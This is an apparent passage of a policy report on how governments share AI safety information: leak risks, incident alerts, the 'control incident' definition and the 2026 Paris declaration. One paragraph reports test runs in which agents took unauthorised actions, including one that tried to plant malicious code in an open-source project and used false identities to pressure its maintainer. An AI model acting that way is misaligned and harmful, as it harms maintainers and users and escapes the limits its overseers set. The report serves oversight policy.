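Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each institute had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

Two institutes: 1 − 0.98² = about 4%

Ten institutes: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = about 18%

If a test that draws out a model's dangerous abilities leaked, an attacker could learn from it how to do the same. Pistillo and Stix reply that governments already exchange sensitive information about nuclear safety, disease and finance, and that tearlines limit what a leak can reveal. But recipients of a tearline can't check its claims, just as the Americans couldn't check those of the informant Curveball. A reasonable compromise would be to send the test method to allies who can run the test themselves and the tearline to everyone else.

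Companies may fear for their commercial secrets, but Pistillo and Stix think they would trust the institutes, most of which neither compete with them nor regulate them. The EU's AI Office does regulate them, so Pistillo and Stix suggest separating its testers from its enforcers, or protecting companies that report in good faith. Trust may not be enough, though. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's institute, which a voluntary scheme would have allowed. Thurnherr accepts that companies' goodwill would matter less if institutes could legally demand information.

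The June ban may have been an overreaction to a warning. Anthropic and the news site CyberScoop both reported that other models, including open-source Chinese ones, could already do what the Amazon researchers had described. A fast alert system could have spread the alarm to a dozen governments before anyone had checked it, but it could also have sent the findings to British testers, who could have checked them. For the zone scheme, the greater danger is too many alerts, since a model that can reason about itself is not an emergency. Institutes could log the early precursors and send alerts only for the later ones.

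Excluding non-members from incident warnings is harder to justify than excluding them from secret research. An agent moving across the internet may enter a system in Wellington or Nairobi as easily as one in London. Zelikow and colleagues would include non-members in the wider circles, which would give them general lessons but not necessarily a prompt warning. The coalition could keep its test methods secret and still promise to notify any government whose systems an agent had entered.

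The most serious objection concerns military framing. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists use talk of an arms race with China to discard the strict safety thresholds of the nuclear age. On this view, a coalition built to stay ahead of China would speed up the development it was supposed to watch. Belfield concedes part of the point, noting that secrecy contributed to Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", in which Americans wrongly believed they had fallen behind the Soviet Union. As remedies, Belfield proposes open debate inside the project, protection for whistleblowers and oversight by Congress and the courts.

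Zelikow and colleagues want to keep civilian institutes in charge, partly to hold the coalition together. But they also want governments to build dangerous models for defensive study and to help the leading companies flourish. Chinese officials would have trouble telling such a programme from preparation for an attack. This objection applies much less to incident notices, which describe to governments what went wrong without giving anyone a better model.

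### What governments had adopted by late 2026

Governments had mostly adopted the modest parts of these proposals. On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that define a "control incident", according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The term covers significant actions by a highly capable agent that break the limits set by its task or by human oversight, without an operator or adversary directing them. Thurnherr had listed such shared definitions among the easiest things to exchange. The Five Eyes warning in June, which NSA and CISA officials also signed, mentioned only hostile use.

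The British government had its own evidence of a case that fits the definition three weeks before the Five Country ministers met in Sydney. On 4 August, Britain's institute published findings that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. Testers had allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, and they found no resulting harm.

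The broadest agreement came on 9 November, when France announced the Paris call for AI safety and security. Its signatories promised "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* They also agreed to a public collection of non-sensitive risk assessments. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement called for tests to cover loss of control as well as malicious use. The announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

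BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Global News also lists Japan. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham took part in the meeting, but BetaKit doesn't list Britain as a signatory.

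Binding reporting rules were less consistent across governments. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, but California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A shared threshold would prevent this kind of mismatch.

No government is publicly known to have adopted the zone taxonomy, built the allied partnership or set up the transatlantic working group. Joint assessment exists in a limited form. The British and American institutes signed a cooperation agreement in 2024, and the British institute shared its test results on an earlier Claude model. The American institute would be the first recipient of most warnings under the zone taxonomy, but its annual budget is only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute, according to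 *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

The same article reports that no US federal law requires developers to disclose safety incidents or dangerous abilities, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September does not require them to notify regulators. A new presidential task force is working on ways to report incidents to the government, but it has no regulatory powers. Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.
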